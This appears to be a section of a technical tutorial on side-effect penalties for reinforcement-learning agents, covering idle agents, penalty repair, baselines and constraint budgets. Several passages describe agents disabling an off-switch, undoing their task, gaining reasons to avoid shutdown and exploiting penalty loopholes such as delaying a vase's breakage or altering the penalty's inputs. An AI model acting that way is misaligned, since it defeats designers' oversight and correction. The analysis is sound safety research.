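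The penalty weight at which a stuck agent starts to move depends on what the agent can do early in training, so it doesn't indicate how the designer should value side effects. The designer can reasonably lower the weight for a while, as in a penalty ramp, but has to raise it again.

The opposite mistake is to treat a stuck agent's lack of side effects as evidence that the penalty works. Under any penalty that is zero for a no-op, an inactive agent incurs no penalty and breaks no vases, even if the penalty ignores broken vases. Very different penalties can therefore look equally good when their agents do nothing. Better training may get the agent to act, and only then can the designer see which side effects the penalty prevents.

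Side effects will usually rise after a successful repair, since the careful plan has a penalty of 2 and doing nothing has none. That is not a reason to undo the repair. If the working agent scores higher at the intended weight but still causes side effects the designer finds unacceptable, training has succeeded and the penalty needs to change.

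## Repairing the penalty

When no policy scores higher than doing nothing, better training cannot help, and the designer has to examine the penalty. Inaction may still be correct, because the agent should leave the task undone if every available plan does more harm than the task is worth, as in the gridworld where the agent could reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch.

### Deciding whether inaction is right

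To decide, the designer can list the effects penalized in the best acting plan, the one with the highest ratio of reward to penalty. For a penalty on changed cells, this is a list of cells. For AUP, it is a list of actions and the auxiliary goals that each made easier or harder. The designer then writes beside each effect how much task reward they would give up to prevent it.

Suppose the careful plan from the four-plan example belongs to a robot that carries a parcel into the next room. At λ = 4 the plan earns 6, loses 8 to the penalty and scores −2. An invented breakdown of the penalty might look like this:

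| Effect | Measured penalty | Cost at λ = 4 | Cost to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot scratches the floor | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| A chair stands somewhere else | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| A door is open that a person would have opened anyway | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| The parcel is in the next room | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 8 | 2.1 |

By the designer's own valuation, the harm totals 2.1, well below the reward of 6, so the robot should carry the parcel and the penalty is wrong. If the floor were an antique mosaic that the designer would give up 7 to protect, the harm would total 7.1 and the robot would be right to do nothing. The designer should draw up the same list for any other plan they would prefer, because a faulty penalty can also rank the plans wrongly.

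If inaction is right, the penalty can stay as it is, and the designer can change the task or the equipment, for example by giving the robot softer wheels. For cases where it is hard to set the right penalty in advance, Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty should prompt the agent to ask the designer for feedback.

### Finding the faulty part

Lowering λ below 3 would make the robot act, but it would also reduce the penalty for the scratch to less than 1.5, although the designer puts the harm at 2. Changing λ is the right repair only if every penalty in the list is too high by about the same factor. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be misspecified, so lowering it also means trusting that reward more.

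In a single environment, a fault in the penalty's scale looks the same as a badly chosen weight, but it returns in the next environment. If a designer doubles the resolution of a square grid, the same scratch covers about four times as many cells, so the old weight is about four times too large. The designer can correct this by choosing an effect of known importance, such as a broken vase, and setting the penalty's units so that this effect receives the right penalty in every environment.

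The penalty includes the open door because the baseline leaves out a change that would have happened anyway. Removing the door lowers the penalty to 1.7 and raises the plan's ratio to 3.5, which is still below 4. The penalty includes the parcel's new position because the measure of change counts the task itself as a side effect. Removing the parcel as well lowers the penalty to 1.2 and raises the ratio to 5, so the robot now acts at λ = 4. The scratch still counts 2 against the plan.

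Lindner and colleagues give an example of a faulty measure that no weight can correct, in which an AI running a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of its waste. Suppose two reactions yield the same product, worth 60, but one releases 10 kg of mostly toxic waste and the other releases 30 kg of oxygen. The toxic reaction has a ratio of 6 and the harmless one a ratio of 2, so the AI runs the toxic reaction at weights below 6 and shuts the plant down at weights above 6. If the penalty counted only toxic waste, the harmless reaction would score higher than doing nothing at every weight. But the designer would then have to specify which effects are bad, and could get that wrong too.

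*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* changes the measure more generally by penalizing only negative effects. This can weaken a safeguard. When Krakovna and colleagues tested penalties with the inaction baseline in the off-switch gridworld, agents penalized only for losses of reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents also penalized for gains did not. However, penalizing gains can also hinder desirable changes.

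The designer can also exempt the effects that the task requires. Armstrong and Levinstein consider an AI that gives stock-market advice. If the advice works, the AI's owners announce that it was good, and the penalty compares only worlds in which that announcement occurs. The AI then incurs no penalty for making its owners rich, but still incurs one for other large changes. In a simpler version, the designer exempts the AI's message itself, but the message can still be dangerous because the penalty no longer covers its contents.

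A narrower penalty avoids many of these problems when the designer knows which actions are bad. Li and Shi advise penalizing specific actions that a program can check, such as a destructive command, and never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking none. They also reward the compliant action and start training with a few scripted examples of it. In their ablation, the penalty without the reward and examples did not reliably produce agents that were both successful and compliant. But people had to write the rules by hand, which a general side-effect penalty is meant to avoid.

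### Environments that react to every action

In some environments, almost any action changes a great deal. Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent there will do nothing unless the penalty's weight is low enough, and that if it does act, it may cause real harm. The penalty for ordinary movement is so large that the extra penalty for a harmful act makes little difference.

Suppose a safe plan earns 6 and a harmful plan earns 10. Any movement at all adds a background penalty of c, and the harm adds 1 more. The safe plan scores higher than the harmful one when λ is above 4, and higher than doing nothing when λ is below 6/c:

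| Background penalty c | Weights at which the safe plan is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0 | Above 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 to 12 |
| 1 | 4 to 6 |
| 1.5 or more | None |

At c = 10, the harmful plan is optimal when λ is below 0.91, and doing nothing is optimal when λ is above 0.91. A designer who lowers λ until the agent acts, no matter how gradually, will therefore get the harmful plan.

Sensitivity matters less if it is limited to unusual actions. Lindner and colleagues give the example of firing onboard weapons, which an agent can avoid without giving up its normal work. The problem grows as agents improve, because an agent that predicts in more detail counts more consequences of moving. Making the agent worse at prediction is a poor remedy, since it must predict well to avoid real side effects.

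One proposed repair is to describe the world more coarsely, so that small differences disappear. This only partly helps, because a chaotic environment can turn a small disturbance into different weather, which is visible at any level of detail. A capable agent may also do better with a finer description, and the designer may not control which description the agent uses.

Another repair compares probabilities instead of single histories. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, whose vote decides a very close election. They argue that the breakfast should count as low impact, because many small events could have swung the result and nobody could have predicted that this one would.

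For example, suppose there is a 50 percent chance of rain next month whether or not a robot makes a delivery. The delivery stirs the air, so the weather with the delivery differs from the weather without it about half the time. A penalty that compares two single histories includes that difference, but one that compares probabilities does not, because the chance of rain is 50 percent either way. If the robot breaks a vase that otherwise had a 1 percent chance of breaking, the probability changes by 99 percentage points, so the penalty that compares probabilities is still large.

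In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method based on this idea. The idea also depends on what the agent can predict. If the agent could predict that its delivery would cause rain, the two probabilities would differ and the background penalty would return.

### Comparing the baselines

The choice of baseline decides whether doing nothing escapes the background penalty:

| Baseline | Effect in a sensitive environment | Main objections |
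|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world drifts away from its starting state whether or not the agent acts, so much of the background penalty cancels | The agent may interfere with natural changes and with other people |
| Inaction | Doing nothing matches the baseline, while acting produces a different history | The agent may undo the result of its task, and inaction may be unsafe |
| Stepwise inaction | Each action can incur a new background penalty | The agent has no reason to undo harm it has set in motion, and inaction may be unsafe |

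In the example with c = 10, a starting-state baseline might also add 10 to the penalty for doing nothing. The safe plan would then score higher than doing nothing at every weight, as it does when c = 0. The starting state is therefore the best of the three baselines at discouraging inaction, but only where the agent cannot prevent the natural changes. If the agent can prevent them, as in the sushi gridworld, the same baseline encourages it to interfere.

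The stepwise baseline can also penalize the agent for harm it intends to prevent. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. In the penalty's forward simulation, the agent does nothing after opening the door, so it receives a penalty for the vase even if it actually closes the door behind it.

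Suppose shopping is worth 5 and the penalty for breaking the vase is 8 after multiplying by λ. An agent that opens the door, closes it and shops scores −3, so doing nothing is optimal, even though the vase would survive. An absolute-difference measure would also penalize closing the door, because that changes what would happen next. Under the inaction baseline, the same actions score 5, because the closed door and intact vase match the baseline. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's own policy after each action, instead of inaction, so that the forecast includes closing the door.

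The inaction baseline allows this useful kind of undoing, but it also allows the agent to rescue a vase, collect its reward and then break the vase. One proposed remedy is to keep rewarding the agent while the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent the undoing may also outweigh the penalty for other side effects, that some tasks have no finished state, and that the agent gains a reason to avoid shutdown. They instead propose using a causal model of the task to protect the consequences of reaching the goal and let the agent undo everything else. This works only for tasks with a clear goal.

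Neither inaction baseline is safe for an agent that controls something continuously, such as the car on the winding road. Krakovna and colleagues instead suggest a default of following the road, but a designer has to define such a default separately for each task.

In the gridworld experiments, relative reachability and attainable utility performed best with the stepwise baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability, which ignores reversible changes, did equally well with the inaction baseline. These results provide little evidence about sensitive environments, since the gridworlds were simple and the agents had a perfect model of what each no-op would do.

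### Setting a budget instead of a weight

A designer who finds it hard to price side effects can limit them instead. The agent then maximizes R(π) subject to P(π) ≤ d, where d is the side-effect budget. Training adjusts the weight as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(P − d))

Here P is the penalty measured in recent episodes, and η sets the size of each adjustment. This rule appears in *Lagrangian Methods*, documentation for OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned weight that rises when the agent exceeds its budget and can fall when the agent is cautious.

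An idle agent uses none of the budget, so the weight λ falls until acting scores higher than doing nothing. In the four-plan example with d = 2 and η = 0.1, an agent that always finds the best plan for the current weight does nothing at λ = 4, and each update lowers λ by 0.2. After six updates λ is 2.8 and the careful plan is optimal. That plan uses exactly the budget of 2, so λ stops changing. If λ starts at 0, the agent follows the ordinary plan, which exceeds the budget by 4, and three updates raise λ to 1.2, where the careful plan is also optimal.

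Lindner and colleagues note that every weight implies some budget. In this example, any weight between 1 and 3 implies a budget of 2, and a weight of 4 implies one of 0. The budget is often easier to choose because it specifies the outcome directly. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) observes that tuning weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem, because a weight has no simple relation to the behavior it produces.

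That work also proves that searching over weights gives up no reward in principle. Each λ has a highest value of R − λ(P − d) that any policy can reach, and the lowest of these values over all λ equals the best reward possible within the budget. For d = 2 this value is 6, the reward of the careful plan. In practice, the algorithm in that work finds a solution that meets the budget but may be only locally optimal. Doing nothing can be such a solution, so optimization can still fail under a budget. In the five-step task, an agent that never works stays idle even after λ has fallen to zero.

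### What a budget does not fix

A budget pushes the agent to act even when inaction is right. If the harm from one unit of side effect really does cancel 4 points of reward, the careful plan does 2 points more harm than good, but an agent with a budget of 2 still carries it out. The designer therefore has to determine whether inaction is correct before replacing the weight with a budget.

With a budget of zero, an idle agent stays idle, because P − d is zero and λ never falls. A budget of 1 is too small for any useful plan in the example, but the rule applies it to the average over episodes, so λ hovers around 3 while the agent alternates between the careful plan and doing nothing. A designer who stopped training during an idle phase would save an inactive agent.

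If natural change adds 5 to every plan's penalty, even an agent that does nothing exceeds a budget of 2. The weight then rises without limit, and the agent either does nothing or starts to prevent the natural change. The designer should add the do-nothing penalty to the budget, raising the budget to 7.

A budget that is too large causes the opposite problem. With d = 8, the weight falls to zero, and the agent would choose a plan with a reward of 10.1 and a penalty of 8 over the ordinary plan, which has a reward of 10 and a penalty of 6.

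**The agent may never settle on one good policy as the weight changes.** With d = 4, the agent earns the best average reward, 8, by following the careful plan half the time and the ordinary plan the other half. The weight moves back and forth around 1, and the agent switches plans each time. The agent meets the budget on average, but if the designer saves it while it is following the ordinary plan, the saved agent exceeds the budget by 50%.

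In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues show that this can happen in very simple tasks. In their example, an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another. No fixed set of weights guarantees that it learns to do so. They let the agent observe the current weights, and they keep updating the weights after training. They prove that the agent then meets its limits in the long run and earns close to the best possible reward, provided that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. Doing nothing is such a policy if it incurs no penalty and d is positive.

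**The weight can overshoot.** With a step size of η = 1, a single update raises the weight λ from 0 to 4, and the agent stops acting. An ideal learner would start acting again once the weight fell, but a real one may have lost the ability to do the task. According to OmniSafe, a large starting weight or step size can lead to low reward, while small ones may let the agent exceed its limit.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, reduced these swings with a method from control engineering. The basic rule responds only to the accumulated excess, so they added one term that responds to the current excess and another that responds to how fast the penalty is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports less oscillation with a controller that also estimates disturbances, though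 so far only in simulation.

Some methods learn a separate weight for each state, which can make the problem worse. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a network may assign heavy penalties to safe states near dangerous ones, and may lose penalties that still apply. The first error could keep an agent from taking a safe path. The paper proposes a quadratic penalty term to stabilize the weights.

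**Average cost can be low even when some episodes are bad.** *Saute RL* (2022) instead lets the agent observe how much of its budget remains in the current episode. In a simulated driving task, the average safety cost during training was 0.22, and at least 99 percent of episodes had a safety cost of zero. With an ordinary adaptive weight, the average was 16.65, and the worst 1 percent of episodes had safety costs of about 64 or more. Task scores were similar. But a strict limit on each episode can forbid every useful plan, as a limit of 1 would in the four-plan example.

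**The budget limits only what the penalty measures.** In the chemical plant, an agent with a waste budget of 10 kg chooses the toxic reaction. In the sensitive environment with c = 10, the harmful plan alone would exceed an average budget of 10.5, but an agent can meet that budget by following the harmful plan in about 95 percent of episodes and doing nothing in the rest. This earns 9.5 on average, compared with 6 for the safe plan. A budget for each episode would lead the agent to choose the safe plan, but only if the designer knew the background penalty precisely.

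### Requiring the task instead

The designer can also require a minimum task reward and minimize side effects subject to that requirement. With a required reward of 6, the careful plan is again the best choice in the four-plan example. An idle agent violates the requirement, so the weight on the task rises until the agent acts.

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, trained a six-legged wheeled robot to stand up using only requirements of this kind, such as reaching a final pose and not falling over. Training adjusted the weight of each requirement automatically. The robot learned to stand up, which it had failed to do with five hand-designed reward functions. The choice of algorithm also mattered, since a version of PPO with adaptive weights failed on the same task.

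This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the requirements concerned the robot's own motion and Ishihara and colleagues do not report that the failed robots stood still to avoid a penalty. They also say the approach suits tasks with a clear standard of success better than tasks such as walking as fast as possible.

Some methods enforce limits by scaling down the agent's reward whenever it violates one. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) identifies a fault in combining this with ordinary penalties. If a violation halves the agent's total reward for a step, it halves the penalties too, and a severe violation can remove them entirely. The paper replaces each penalty with a bounded reward for the desired behavior, such as using little power. A motionless robot may earn much of that reward, so a designer who makes this change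 has to measure the score for doing nothing again.

### The cost of more training

At λ = 4, every plan that acts in the four-plan example scores below doing nothing, and no exploration method can change that. A demonstration can teach the agent the careful plan, but further training on the same objective favors doing nothing. To keep the agent on the careful plan, the designer would have to leave in an imitation bonus of more than 2, which would weaken the penalty by an amount nobody had chosen.

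A penalty ramp can leave the agent doing the task even though doing nothing would score higher, as in the five-step task when the penalty weight is above its critical value. The agent does the task only because training failed to find the better option. This may look like a successful repair, but a later round of training, with more exploration or a different optimizer, may find that option.

Stronger search carries a different risk if the designer has only shown that inaction is optimal among the plans that one network can represent. A more capable agent may then find a plan that lowers the measured penalty without reducing the harm. If a proven upper bound covers every possible plan and shows that inaction is optimal, stronger search can't find a plan that scores better.

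Krakovna and colleagues note that the early version of AUP compared the outcomes of acting and waiting at a single future time step, so it missed anything that happened later. A better planner could put the vase on a conveyor belt so long that the vase would break only after that step. If this plan earned 6 with a measured penalty of 0.5, it would score 4 at λ = 4. The agent would start to work, but the vase would still break. Armstrong and Levinstein worry about a related loophole, in which an AI changes how it processes the information that goes into its own penalty.

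The designer should therefore repair the penalty before making the agent more capable. After changing the penalty, the designer can rescore the known plans, including some plainly harmful ones, without any training. The plan the designer wants should now score higher than both doing nothing and the harmful plans. If it does, but the retrained agent still does nothing, the remaining fault is in the training.
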